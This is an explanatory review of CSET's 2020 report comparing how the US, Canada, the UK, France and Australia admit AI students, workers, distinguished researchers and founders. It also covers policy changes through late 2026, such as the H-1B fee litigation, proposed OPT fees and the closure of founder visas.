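# "Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent": CSET's 2020 comparison of five countries

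## What did the report compare, and how?

*Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent* (Huang and Arnold, 2020) compares US immigration rules with those of Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Australia. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research organization that studies how new technologies affect security, published it in June 2020. CSET researchers Tina Huang and Zachary Arnold use "AI talent" to mean students, workers, internationally known researchers and company founders in artificial intelligence. They wrote for American policymakers and were worried that US rules, many of them decades old, would eventually drive such people to other countries.

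### The 2019 papers and the usual path

The comparison grew out of earlier CSET work on the American system alone. In *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) reviewed the visas that bring AI workers into the United States and concluded that immigration policy was making the country's AI sector less competitive. Huang was one of the four authors. Another CSET study from 2019, led by Remco Zwetsloot, traced the education and careers of thousands of recent AI graduates. According to Axios' *A threat to American AI talent*, it found that 80 percent of the international students stayed in the country after graduating, and that this share had been steady for years. Most stayed despite the problems the first study described, but Zwetsloot's group thought that coming changes, including tighter immigration rules, could end the pattern.

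Arnold and colleagues ended their paper by promising to review other countries' immigration policies and "their impact on those countries' recruitment and retention of AI talent". The 2020 study reviews the policies but doesn't measure their impact. Huang and Arnold concede that data on impact are scarce, and they offer only scattered visa counts.

Both papers take for granted the path that most foreign AI workers follow. In the United States, as Arnold and colleagues described it in 2019, a person arrives on a student visa, which lasts as long as their studies. After graduating, they can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), or for up to three years if their degree is in science or engineering. To stay longer, they usually need a temporary work visa, which lets them work for a limited period, normally for one employer. The main one for skilled workers is the H-1B. The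 employer has to apply for it, and the government holds a lottery because applications far outnumber places. The next step is a green card, which grants permanent residence, the right to live and work in the country indefinitely without being a citizen. An employer usually has to sponsor that too. After five years with a green card, most people can apply for citizenship.

Each stage requires a separate application, and a person can get stuck at any of them. Not every country follows this order. Canada, for example, commonly gave permanent residence to skilled workers who had never held a Canadian work permit.

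### Which countries, and why not China

Huang and Arnold wanted rivals that, like the United States, were rich, technologically advanced democracies whose universities and companies work on AI. They also wanted countries that had recently passed or announced changes meant to attract skilled immigrants. The five countries in the sample hosted 56 percent of the world's international students in 2017.

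The first finding in the summary is that the four foreign countries had all adopted major reforms to attract technical talent within the previous five years, and that the United States had not. But Huang and Arnold picked the four partly because of those reforms, so the finding is no evidence that the United States was unusual in not reforming. The sample is still suitable for studying what reform looks like. Arnold and colleagues had named London, Toronto, Bangalore, Beijing and Berlin as places where AI money and people were going, and three of those five cities are in countries that the comparison leaves out.

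China is not one of the five countries compared, although a later report cites the study for a claim about Chinese policy. IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), a set of recommendations from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, names Canada, the UK and China as countries with targeted immigration policies for AI talent, and cites only this study, by Huang and Arnold. The study supports the claim for Canada and the UK, but it has no chart or section on Chinese immigration rules. It discusses China mainly as a country whose citizens wait a long time for American green cards.

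The mix-up may go back to the 2019 paper, in which Arnold and colleagues listed Canada, China, France, the United Kingdom and Australia as examples of countries that had recently changed their rules for students and workers in high-tech fields. The 2020 comparison covers every country on that list except China. Huang and Arnold do not say why they left China out, but they wanted to compare democracies, which would explain it.

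IFP also wrongly credits Huang and Arnold's report with a survey of people with AI doctorates, in which a third of those who had left the United States called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. Huang and Arnold did not run a survey, though CSET had planned one as a separate project.

### Four kinds of people

The comparison has a chapter for each of four groups:

- **Students** are in higher education, undergraduate or graduate, in a field related to AI.
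- **Workers** have a higher-education degree and hold, or are looking for, an AI-related job.
- **Distinguished workers** already have an international reputation in AI or a related field, with prizes, patents or publications to show for it. Huang and Arnold guess that the whole world has thousands of them, or perhaps the low tens of thousands.
- **Entrepreneurs** are leaving their own country to start an AI-related business.

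Most visas in the comparison serve broader groups, such as graduates or technology workers, so Huang and Arnold had to judge which visa someone in AI would most likely get. For Australia, they searched the official list of skilled occupations for the word "computer". For the United States, they treated the H-1B as the worker's visa. They left out the L visa, for transfers inside multinational companies, and the J visa, for visiting scholars, interns and trainees, reasoning that fewer AI workers probably use those.

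That is true, but the J visa accounts for a sizable share of arrivals with AI skills. In provisional estimates from 2019, Arnold and colleagues put yearly arrivals with significant AI skills at "several thousand" on the H-1B, "a few thousand" on the J-1 and about a thousand on the L-1. Leaving out the J visa excludes many of the visiting researchers, who are an odd group to omit from a study of AI talent.

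### Reading the rules

For each group and country, Huang and Arnold read the government websites that explain visas and the national laws and regulations behind them. Because official pages can omit processing delays and the unwritten habits of the officials who decide cases, they also read articles by law firms, journalists and consultants, and asked people who work with these immigration systems to review the draft.

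The acknowledgments name six such reviewers, two each for Canada and France and one each for the UK and Australia, but none specifically for the United States. The British reviewer worked at a law firm. The Australian reviewer was a Global Talent Officer at the Australian embassy, a role in Australia's effort to recruit skilled people, and one of the French reviewers was a migration counselor at France's mission to the European Union. The reviewers surely knew the rules, but these last two worked for governments under comparison. The reviewers also supplied some of the report's information, and for a fair number of answers the only citation is an email from one of them.

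The sourcing is uneven elsewhere too. Nearly every answer about permanent residence and citizenship in France relies on a single guide from Expatica, a commercial website for people living abroad, rather than on French law.

### The question-and-answer charts

Each chapter ends with a chart. The rows are questions that a person deciding where to move might ask, such as "Can I work while I study?" or "Can I stay if I lose my job?", and the columns are the five countries. The charts cover 37 questions: 8 for students, 13 for workers, 9 for distinguished workers and 7 for entrepreneurs.

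Huang and Arnold colored each answer. Red means the policy would significantly restrict AI talent from coming or settling long term, yellow means it is moderately restrictive, and green means it is favorable. Gray means the question does not apply, for example because the country has no such visa. They give no threshold between moderate and significant restriction, so the colors are their judgments.

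For example, one row of the workers' chart is for the question "Is the temporary work permit/visa uncapped?", meaning whether the government can issue them without an annual limit.

| Country | Answer | Source that Huang and Arnold cite |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No. The limit on the H-1B is 85,000 a year, with some exceptions, and demand consistently exceeds it | US immigration agency's web page |
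| Canada | Yes | Email from a reviewer, December 2019 |
| Australia | Yes | Email from a reviewer, October 2019 |
| United Kingdom | Yes, in effect: applications rarely reach the cap | Email from a reviewer, November 2019 |
| France | Yes | Email from a reviewer, November 2019 |

At a glance the United States stands alone against four open countries. But the British "yes" is a different kind of answer from the other three. In 2019 the UK still had an annual limit of 20,700 on the visa in question. Between December 2017 and March 2018 the government turned away 6,080 applicants because of it, 1,638 of them in engineering or technology roles, and it took later exemptions to relieve the pressure. For the UK, then, the answer describes how a cap was working in late 2019, whereas for the United States it describes the cap itself. (Since American demand did exceed the cap every year, the contrast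 survives. It is just narrower than "capped" against "uncapped".)

According to the same chart, all five countries require a job offer to apply for a temporary work visa, even where those visas are uncapped.

The charts contain some plain mistakes. The entries on whether France has a post-study work visa and an entrepreneur visa both read "Yes, if the applicant has been accepted to an approved institution." That is the answer to the question about student visas, so it looks like a copying error. The summary contains a worse mistake. It says Australia has no formal cap on permanent residence, while the chapter on workers gives an annual cap of 160,000. The chapters are the safer source to quote.

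### What the method leaves out

Huang and Arnold do not combine the colors into an overall score or rank the five countries. Counting green cells would not produce a meaningful ranking, because "N/A" can mark either a gap in a country's policy or a policy the country doesn't need. The United States has "N/A" for six of the seven entrepreneur questions because it had no entrepreneur visa. Canada and France have "N/A" for most of the distinguished-worker questions because, in Huang and Arnold's view, their ordinary visas already served these workers well enough.

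The French and British answers apply only to people from outside the European Union. A Polish engineer moving to Paris in 2020 needed none of the visas in the French column, so the charts understate how easily French employers could hire from other EU countries.

Huang and Arnold say they do not address institutional prestige, the cost of living, perceived opportunity, the health of the economy, or social and cultural factors. The report also omits pay, research funding, and the scholarships, stipends and business support that Arnold and colleagues had described in 2019 as a separate front in the competition for AI talent. A doctoral student choosing between Stanford and Toronto would probably think about most of these before reading any visa rules.

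The charts also describe rules more than decisions. Huang and Arnold give processing times and, in the text, the number of people who received certain visas, but they do not compare how often each country refuses AI workers who meet the published conditions. The practitioners reviewed a draft to catch gaps between law and practice, but comments from a handful of experts cannot replace data on refusal rates.

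### June 2020

Huang and Arnold finished the text before the COVID-19 pandemic and added a note warning that the pandemic would probably change migration and policy. Most of the web pages they cite date from the second half of 2019, with a few from as late as April 2020.

For engineers abroad without a visa, the American column of the workers' chart was out of date almost as soon as it appeared, because U.S. policy changed in the month of publication. On June 22, 2020, President Trump signed a proclamation suspending entry on new H-1B visas from June 24 until the end of the year, citing unemployment, which had reached 13.3 percent in May. The order also covered L visas, H-2B visas for seasonal and other temporary workers, and J visas for groups such as interns, trainees and au pairs, though not for research scholars. It did not apply to people who were already in the United States or who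 held a valid visa. The Migration Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, estimated that the order would block H-1B visas for 29,000 people in the second half of 2020, according to The Economist's *Highly skilled migrants are no longer welcome in America. Maybe*.

The order also drew press attention to CSET. A news article that CSET posted on its website cited the center's figure that more than a third of H-1B holders had an AI-related degree. In an MIT Technology Review story about the suspension, Huang said that America's main competitors were "going in a different direction" and expected them to take advantage of it by making their own rules faster and more lenient. The story thus used the contrast between the five countries to comment on a presidential order issued after Huang and Arnold wrote the report. They later wrote about new restrictions on foreign students, as CSET noted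 in a roundup of its work.

MIT Technology Review followed with an opinion piece, *The US is turning away the world's best minds*, which described American policy as a bet that talented foreigners would put up with a dysfunctional immigration process for what the country offers. It argued that the odds were getting worse, but granted that the bet had worked for decades. The caps that Huang and Arnold criticize were in place for much of that time.

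## How easily can AI students and workers stay?

In 2020 a foreign graduate in AI could usually start work legally in any of the five countries. The differences appeared when the first permit ran out and the graduate needed a longer visa or permanent residence.

The table gives the rules as Huang and Arnold found them in 2020, plus a row for the United States in late 2026. The rows for the other four countries are not a reliable guide to their current rules. The UK, for example, had already announced a two-year visa for graduates and the end of its cap on skilled workers, both planned for 2021.

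| Country and date | Work after graduation | Main temporary work visa | Route to permanent residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | OPT: one year, or three in science and engineering | H-1B: three years, usually renewable once; 85,000 a year, by lottery | Green card, usually with an employer as sponsor; 140,000 a year, at most 7 percent per country |
| United States, late 2026 | Same lengths; government proposes fees of $70,000 and $30,000 | Same cap; lottery weighted by wage; courts have blocked a $100,000 fee, and government proposes one of $103,265 | Same caps; government has suspended at least eight large employers from a required step |
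| Canada, 2020 | Three years after a program of two years or more; once only | Uncapped work permit, in two to eight weeks | Express Entry, by points; no job offer needed |
| United Kingdom, 2020 | No general visa; a year for PhD graduates and four to six months for others to find a job | Tier 2 (General): up to six years; cap rarely reached | After five years in the country |
| France, 2020 | One year to find a job or start a company | Talent Passport: four years, renewable, uncapped | After five years in the country |
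| Australia, 2020 | Two to four years, depending on the degree | Several uncapped visas, typically two to four years for AI workers | Permanent work visas, mostly with points and a nomination; 160,000 cap on permanent migration |

### Canada and the American lottery

Huang and Arnold contrast the United States most often with Canada. An employer in Canada could get an uncapped work permit for a foreign engineer in two to eight weeks, at any time of year. Under a fast track called the Global Skills Strategy, Canada promised some highly skilled workers a permit within two weeks.

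The United States held one H-1B lottery a year, in April, with hundreds of thousands of applications for 85,000 places. In 2019, employers filed enough petitions to reach the cap in five days. A company that found the right machine-learning engineer in May could have that person working in Toronto by July, but to hire them in California it had to wait for the next April's lottery, and might not get a place. Small firms struggled most, because sponsoring a worker is expensive and the money could be wasted.

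Canada also offered quick permanent residence. Its Express Entry system scores candidates on factors such as age, education and work experience, and the government invites those with the most points to apply. Applications took about six to nine months. Candidates did not need a job offer, and those with too few points could earn more while working on a temporary permit.

Huang and Arnold call Express Entry uncapped, which is true but a little generous. If the government invites only the top scorers, the cut-off score still limits who can stay, and an endnote says recent cut-offs had been unusually high. New graduates with only a bachelor's degree were the most likely to miss out. They often struggled to find the skilled jobs that earn points, and they could not get a second post-study permit if they went back for a master's degree.

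Still, Canada's Express Entry had brought in 319,135 skilled workers since 2015, or more than 60,000 a year, a large number for a country with about a ninth of the American population. The fast track was much smaller, with 24,000 workers in its first two years.

The American system compared less badly for people whose home countries did not fill their green card quota. A Brazilian engineer, for example, might well have settled faster in the US than in the UK. Once such a worker had a job and a willing sponsor, officials took 10 to 19 months to process the green card. In the UK and France, the same worker had to spend five years in the country before applying for permanent residency.

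Life on a temporary visa was harder in the United States in other ways. It was the only one of the five countries where the families of foreign students could not work, and the families of H-1B workers generally couldn't either. An H-1B worker who lost a job had 60 days to leave. Australia and the UK gave sponsored workers about the same time to find another employer, while workers in Canada and France could stay until their permits expired.

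### Australia's graduate visa

Of the five countries, Australia had the most generous rules for foreign graduates. They could stay on a visa for two years after a bachelor's degree, three after a master's and four after a PhD, even without a job. But research that Huang and Arnold cite found that up to 56 percent of the people on this visa were unemployed or working outside their field.

Many of these graduates reported that employers preferred to hire citizens and permanent residents. But permanent residence typically required skilled work in the field they had studied, so those who took low-skilled jobs to get by were hurting their chances of staying.

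The 56 percent figure covers graduates in general, and it counts both people without work and people who had jobs in another field. AI graduates may have done better, since employers were short of them. But the finding is a good reason not to judge a country by the length of its post-study visa, because even a four-year permit does little for a graduate whom no employer will hire.

### The green card queue

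The United States grants 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, of which at most 7 percent, or 9,800, can go to people from any one country. Spouses and children count toward both limits, so if every worker brought a spouse and one child, 9,800 green cards would cover fewer than 3,300 workers. The per-country limit is the same for India as for Iceland, so it doesn't affect engineers from most countries, but those from India and China can wait years or decades.

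Huang and Arnold say Indians wait an average of 89 years before they can apply for a green card. They cite an article by David Bier of the libertarian Cato Institute about a backlog of more than a million skilled immigrants. The figure makes more sense as the wait for someone joining the back of the line, since everyone ahead has less time to go. A line of about 870,000 Indians would take 89 years to clear at 9,800 green cards a year, and a line that long is consistent with a total backlog of over a million.

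This estimate shows that, under the 2020 rules, an Indian engineer joining the line had no realistic prospect of reaching the front. It isn't a forecast for a particular engineer, because it could only come true if Congress left the caps alone until the next century and people stayed in line for longer than a working life. Cato expected 205,665 of the Indians already waiting to die before they reached the front. The estimate is also at least six years old, so it doesn't show how long the wait is in 2026.

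Workers waiting for a green card can keep renewing an H-1B beyond the usual six years, but they still need an employer to sponsor them. To change jobs, they must find a new employer willing to take over the sponsorship, which makes it hard to leave a large company for a start-up.

Huang and Arnold are inconsistent about how much this matters for Silicon Valley. They write in the summary that Indian nationals make up 25 percent of its technical workforce, but in the chapter on workers that they make up 25 percent of its *foreign* workers. Elsewhere they report that about 65 percent of Silicon Valley's computer and mathematics workers are foreign born, so the chapter's figure would make Indians only about 16 percent of the whole technical workforce.

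The summary is probably closer. Both versions draw on a 2017 data series on the share of *residents* in technical jobs by place of origin, which is not the same as nationality. Some of the Indian-born engineers in that 25 percent must already have had green cards or American citizenship, so they weren't waiting for permanent residence.

### Two recommendations and a weighted lottery

Huang and Arnold first recommend improving temporary visas. They suggest that the United States consider lifting the cap for specific groups of technology workers in high demand and issuing their visas year-round. Their second recommendation is to expand permanent residence by raising the caps, letting them vary, exempting qualified AI workers, or abolishing the per-country limits.

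By late 2026 the United States had done none of this. In July the H-1B limit was still 65,000 visas plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency PTI. The green card caps had not changed either.

The government did change the H-1B draw, which gave every applicant the same chance until 2026. Since February 2026, each applicant gets one to four entries, depending on how the offered salary compares with local pay for that occupation. If 400 people apply, with 100 at each of the four wage levels, there are 1,000 entries, of which the top group holds 400 and the bottom group 100.

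The weighted lottery probably helps the AI workers whom companies want most. A new PhD with a very high offer from a leading lab can get four entries despite having little experience. But most new graduates start on lower pay, as do many people at startups that offer shares to make up for modest salaries. Their odds are worse than under the old lottery, and the lottery still takes place only once a year.

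### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation imposing a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Employers normally pay about $2,000 to $5,000, according to Pavithran's Gulf News article *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*. The administration argued that some companies use the program to hire cheaper foreign workers instead of Americans. Business groups replied that they need the program because they can't find enough people for skilled jobs.

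The order generally exempted ordinary renewals and foreigners already in the United States on student visas. For example, the fee would usually not apply to a Stanford graduate moving from OPT to an H-1B, but it would apply to an engineer hired directly from Bangalore.

The courts have mostly gone against the government:

- **June 2026:** Judge Leo Sorokin, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reported. Sorokin held that it was an unlawful tax.
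- **July 24:** An appeals court in Boston refused to suspend that ruling, according to Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. The government had not shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority for the charge, as Mehta, in *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, explained.
- **September 18:** The White House announced that Trump had extended the order for another year anyway.
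- **Late September:** A second federal judge, in California, threw out the policies that put the fee into practice. The agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedures, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

As of early October, the order was formally in place, but two judges had blocked the fee. The government's appeal in Boston was pending in September, and another court was considering a separate challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby.

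Meanwhile the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had started on a replacement. In August 2026, its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a permanent charge of $103,265 on every new petition that counts toward the cap. DHS says the charge would recover part of what several departments spend on running the legal immigration system, and relies on a law that lets the government charge for the full cost of immigration services. The plan looks designed to survive in court, because presenting the charge as cost recovery might answer the objection that the fee is a tax, and the plan goes through the public comment process that a proclamation skips.

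The proposed replacement would be worse for AI graduates than the 2025 order. It covers all petitions under the cap, including those for people with American advanced degrees, so graduates mostly unaffected by that order would need an employer willing to pay the fee. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, the fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year. No final rule appears to have been issued by early December 2026.

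The administration also plans to scrap the grace period for H-1B workers who lose their jobs. The plan had cleared a key review by mid-September, according to a Gulf News headline beside Pavithran's article.

### Fees for work after graduation

Huang and Arnold treated OPT as one of the stronger parts of the American system, though they noted that the first Trump administration had considered abolishing it. OPT survived, and its time limits were unchanged in October 2026, according to the Department of Homeland Security's press release, *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026).

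The same release announced a plan to charge large fees for OPT. Under DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), the initial period would cost $70,000 and any later one $30,000. Fees for a science graduate who used all three years would therefore total $100,000. If an employer then sponsored that graduate for an H-1B under the other proposal, the total would exceed $200,000, not counting any green card costs.

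DHS cites fraud and the protection of American workers as its reasons. It says its investigators have found suspect worksites and "pay-to-stay" schemes, which exploit the program to keep people in the country. The department expects the fees to make universities more selective about whom they recommend for OPT. A spokesperson said students would have to "justify their worth to employers", which suggests DHS wants fees high enough to screen people out.

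The Chamber of Commerce opposes the plan. In its *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, Shen (2026) accepts that the fraud is serious but argues that a flat fee would fall almost entirely on students, schools and employers who have done nothing wrong. The university would have to pay before it could recommend a student, and a student who did an internship during the degree could trigger the charge more than once. Shen also argues that the law allows DHS to recover the cost of its services, but that the department used the H-1B fee as its benchmark and has not shown that OPT costs anything like $70,000 per student.

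Xinhua reported in *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026) that NAFSA, an association of international educators, called the plan the latest in a series of changes creating "deep uncertainty" for foreign students.

The Chamber has the stronger argument about fraud. A fee this high would certainly stop many sham placements, but it would stop most real ones too. Leading AI companies could probably afford it for a researcher they badly wanted, but a start-up or a university laboratory usually could not. The public comment period closed on November 9, 2026, according to NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), a page that tracks federal rules, and the fees do not appear to have taken effect since.

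### Companies suspended from the green card process

On October 8, 2026, the day the OPT proposal was due for official publication, the government also closed the usual route to a green card for workers at some large companies. Before sponsoring most green cards, an employer must get the Labor Department to certify that no qualified American is available for the job. Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling announced that the department would not accept new applications from the suspended companies or process their pending ones. Reuters' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026) names Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata, Wipro, HCL and Capgemini.

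Officials alleged fraud and said they wanted the companies to hire more Americans. Vice President JD Vance told Microsoft that "you've got to hire great American workers". The government also announced investigations of nine universities, including Harvard, Yale and Stanford, for allegedly bringing in international students to undercut American wages. Reuters gives no end date for the suspensions.

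Most of the companies on the list sell IT services, but Microsoft is a major AI employer. The timing of the application matters a great deal for its Indian engineers. A worker's place in the green card line normally dates from the day the employer files for certification, so each month of suspension puts a new applicant a month further back.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors high-skilled immigration, criticized the decision the same day. In *Don't Push Global Talent to America's Competitors* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro said the government should investigate companies that abuse the system and hold them accountable, without making it harder for legitimate workers to stay. He warned that the policy would drive those workers to countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

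## Do special visas for leading researchers and founders work?

An AI researcher with an international reputation can apply for a US visa without entering the H-1B lottery. In 2020 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each had special visas for such people, and every country in the comparison except the United States had a visa for company founders. The researcher visas have since attracted many more people, at least in the UK and Australia. The founder visas have gone badly. By late 2026 Canada and Australia had closed theirs, and the British government's advisers wanted to scrap the UK's.

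### Leading researchers

Huang and Arnold argue that Canada and France needed no special visa, because anyone with the reputation such a visa requires would very likely qualify for Express Entry or for France's uncapped Talent Passport. This is more convincing for France, where the researcher mainly needed a job. Canada's Express Entry gave no points for prizes or publications, and no age points to anyone aged 45 or over, so an eminent professor could rank below a young engineer. The professor could still come on a work permit or with a province's backing.

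The other three countries had these routes in 2020:

| Route | Who qualified | Job offer | Annual limit | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US O-1 temporary visa | People with "sustained national or international acclaim" | Nearly always needed an employer as sponsor | None | Six to seven months |
| US EB-1 green card | People of "extraordinary ability" | Not required, but few applied without an employer | 40,040, including families | 18 to 20 months |
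| UK Global Talent visa | Recognized or emerging leaders with an endorsement from an approved body | Not required | None | About 11 weeks |
| Australian Distinguished Talent visa | People with internationally recognized achievements and an Australian nominator | Not required | Part of the 160,000 cap on permanent migration | Unknown |

Huang and Arnold complain that criteria like these are vague and subjective. They suggest that all three governments write more specific ones for AI.

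The Australian visa gave people permanent residence immediately, but only 109 people moved to Australia on it in 2017–18, and 70 the following year. Huang and Arnold attribute the low numbers to limited knowledge of the visa. They call it uncapped in the text but include it under the 160,000 limit in their chart. The chart is probably right, though a visa with 70 arrivals a year was unlikely to reach a limit of that size.

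In November 2019 Australia launched a Global Talent program, with recruiters overseas and personal help for candidates in seven sectors, including data science. In 2020–21 the program granted 9,584 places, counting family members. That fits the idea that few people had known about the old visa, but publicity can't be the only reason. The government had also set aside 15,000 places, and it looked for people who could expect a high salary in a target sector, an easier test than winning a major prize. Since Australia had closed its borders for the pandemic, many of the recipients must already have been living there. In December 2024 the government replaced the program with the National Innovation visa, which is by invitation only.

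### The UK's Global Talent visa

The Global Talent visa was four months old when Huang and Arnold published, so they judged its prospects by the visa it replaced. Grants of the old Exceptional Talent visa rose 50 percent from 2018 to 2019, to 1,176, and nearly half went to people in digital technology. Grants never reached the old visa's cap of 2,000.

The UK issued 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way*. That is more than five times the 2019 figure, but the 2025 total probably includes applicants' families. AcademicJobs' *UK Talent Visas Stagnate as Migration Advisory Committee Review Begins* gives totals of 1,500 to 2,000 a quarter including dependants, which is consistent with 6,655 for the year. Growth has also stopped, since the 2025 total was 10 percent below the 2023 peak.

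Better evidence comes from *Talent routes review* (2026), published on November 17 by the Migration Advisory Committee, which independently advises the UK government. The committee found that the visa was largely meeting its objectives. It estimated that people who arrived on the visa in 2022–23 would benefit the public finances by about £420,000 each over their lifetimes, or £2.2 billion in total, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. On average, they earned about as much as people on the ordinary Skilled Worker visa in the same industries.

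The committee was less happy that between 8 and 21 percent of main applicants earned less than £12,571 in their second year. The range is wide because some people with no recorded earnings may never have moved to the UK. Low pay in the creative industries explains part of the problem, since the visa covers artists as well as academics and technologists. AI researchers may well do better than these averages.

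NCUB, a British organization that brings universities and businesses together, was less positive. It told the committee that uptake was low and that the visa overlapped with the Skilled Worker route. If many of these researchers would have come on a Skilled Worker visa anyway, the £2.2 billion measures the researchers' value, and the visa itself added much less. *Global Talent visa evaluation* (Ames, Jensen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study for the Home Office, can't show whether they would have, because it covered only people who had obtained the visa.

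In August 2026, more than 100 companies gained the power to recommend candidates for the global talent visa (Alencar, 2026, *Private firms to recommend global talent visa picks for first time*). This could help AI researchers at companies, who often can't publish their best work and so have less to show an academic panel.

### The O-1 and EB-1

The United States issued 16,904 O-1 visas in 2018 and 17,751 in 2019, far more than the UK or Australia issued under their own special visa programs. But these totals are a poor measure of how many AI workers receive O-1s, because they include actors, musicians and athletes and leave out anyone who switched to O-1 status while already in the country, as a graduate of an American university often would.

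An O-1 holder's spouse cannot work, and the researcher still needs a green card to settle permanently. The EB-1 is the obvious choice, but the per-country cap applies to it too, so a leading Indian or Chinese researcher could avoid the H-1B lottery and still face a green card backlog.

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to modernize the rules for AI experts, including those for the O-1 and EB-1. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides these cases, made several changes to its guidance. In October 2024 it confirmed that EB-1 applicants could count prizes they had won as part of a team, which matters because most AI papers have many authors. In January 2025 it gave more examples of the evidence that O-1 applicants in emerging technologies could use, and confirmed that a founder's own company could file the petition.

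President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to keep improving the system but did not cancel guidance that the agency had already published. A second order that week required officials to review what their agencies had done under Biden's order. The main obstacles were the green card caps, which Congress sets and neither president could change alone.

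In September 2025 Trump created the Gold Card, which lets officials count a $1 million gift to the government as evidence that the giver qualifies for an EB-1 or EB-2 green card. The supply of these green cards is limited, so each one that goes to a donor leaves one fewer for researchers.

Slow processing is a risk for all of these applicants. The immigration agency's net backlog grew by 65 percent in a year, to 6.3 million applications in September 2025, according to NFAP's *Analysis of USCIS Denial Rates for High Skilled Immigrants and Temporary Visas* (2026). Most of the increase came from the administration's decision to end humanitarian programs, so the figure doesn't measure delays in O-1 or EB-1 cases.

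### How badly were founder visas doing in 2020?

Huang and Arnold conclude that the other four countries' entrepreneur visas "have largely failed". They had usable figures for three of the four, and these vary a lot in quality.

The strongest evidence comes from Australia. Between September 2016 and January 2019, the government received only 25 applications for its entrepreneur visa and granted eight, according to figures obtained through a freedom of information request.

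Huang and Arnold report that only 100 people, including family members, moved to Canada on the Start-up Visa from 2013 to 2016. They cite two news articles from February and June 2016, so the count covers about the first three years of the program and was four years old when they used it.

The British comparison is the weakest. Only four people applied for the new Innovator visa in its first three months, compared with 1,900 applications for the previous entrepreneur visa in all of 2018, or about 475 per quarter. Applications still collapsed, but the timing exaggerates the drop. Applicants needed an endorsement first, and the endorsement system was not fully working even in late 2019. Anyone with an application ready in early 2019 also had good reason to submit it under the old rules.

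Huang and Arnold found no figures at all for France, where founders needed an approved incubator or accelerator to support their business plan.

They give three main reasons for the poor results:

- **Endorsement.** Outside organizations decided which founders could apply. In Canada these were investor groups, and critics accused them of bias and delay.
- **Money.** Australian practitioners blamed high funding requirements, among other things.
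- **Slow processing.** A Canadian application took 12 to 16 months, and some immigration lawyers had stopped recommending the visa.

The endorsement requirement is the most likely reason applications fell in the UK. The funding threshold can't explain the drop, because the new visa required only £50,000 to invest, while most applicants for the old one had needed £200,000.

### What happened to the founder visas

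Demand for Canada's Start-up Visa was too low in the 2020 figures but later became too high. The program promised permanent residence in six months, but waits grew to more than ten years, according to IMI Daily's *Canada Suspends Start-Up Visa, Hints at New Replacement in 2026*. The immigration department blamed the gap between the number of applications it took in and the number of people it could admit.

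Canada stopped accepting new Start-up Visa applications on December 31, 2025, according to IRCC's *Update on Immigration Measures for Entrepreneurs* (2025). Founders who already had a commitment from an approved organization could apply until June 30, 2026, as IRCC's *Start-up Visa Program* page confirms. Canada is developing a replacement, the High Impact Start-up Pilot, but it had no criteria or launch date by November 2026, according to Immigration.ca (2026), a law firm's website. The government plans to admit about 1,500 people in 2027 through the old Start-up Visa and a program for the self-employed, up from an earlier target of 500, but only to clear the backlog.

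Huang and Arnold were right that slow processing was a serious flaw. But the later history shows that admissions can be a misleading measure of demand, since a visa that few people want and a visa with a ten-year line can both produce a few hundred new residents a year.

Founders can still apply to entrepreneur programs in some Canadian provinces, though Saskatchewan and Ontario have closed theirs. Most of these programs give founders a work permit first and nominate them for permanent residence only after the business has met agreed targets, whereas the Start-up Visa let founders stay even if the business failed.

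In April 2023 the UK replaced the Innovator visa with the Innovator Founder visa, which dropped the £50,000 minimum but kept the endorsement requirement. The government was still updating its official list, UK Visas and Immigration's *Endorsing bodies* (2023), in August 2026. Three months later, the Migration Advisory Committee concluded that the new visa was performing badly enough to justify abolishing it. Too many of the businesses were doing poorly even after several years, and most visa holders had low incomes. A few companies did very well, but not well enough to make up for the rest.

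In 2020, Huang and Arnold thought that unrealistic tests of business success were keeping founders away, whereas the British committee thinks the tests let in too many weak businesses. If the government keeps the visa, the committee wants founders to wait five years for permanent residence instead of three, and to meet tougher measures of success. NCUB was broadly positive about the visa. As of November 2026, abolition was only a recommendation.

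The two diagnoses agree about endorsement. According to Electronic Immigration Network, the committee saw a possible conflict of interest in letting endorsing bodies sell support services to founders they assess. It would let them sell these services only to founders endorsed by another body. Assessing founders is hard even without that conflict. The bodies told the committee they could spot some of the most successful businesses from the first application, but not many of the others.

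Australia removed the funding threshold from its entrepreneur visa in 2021, then closed the whole business migration program to new applicants in July 2024. France kept a route for founders, and a 2024 law merged it with the permits for other business projects and investors. Without figures on how many founders use the French route or how their companies do, we can't tell whether it works.

### A founder visa for the United States

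The 2020 report's third recommendation is that the United States create an entrepreneur visa that avoids the other countries' mistakes. Huang and Arnold don't say how much money a founder should need, who should judge the business, or how many visas to issue. The British and Canadian governments have struggled with all three questions.

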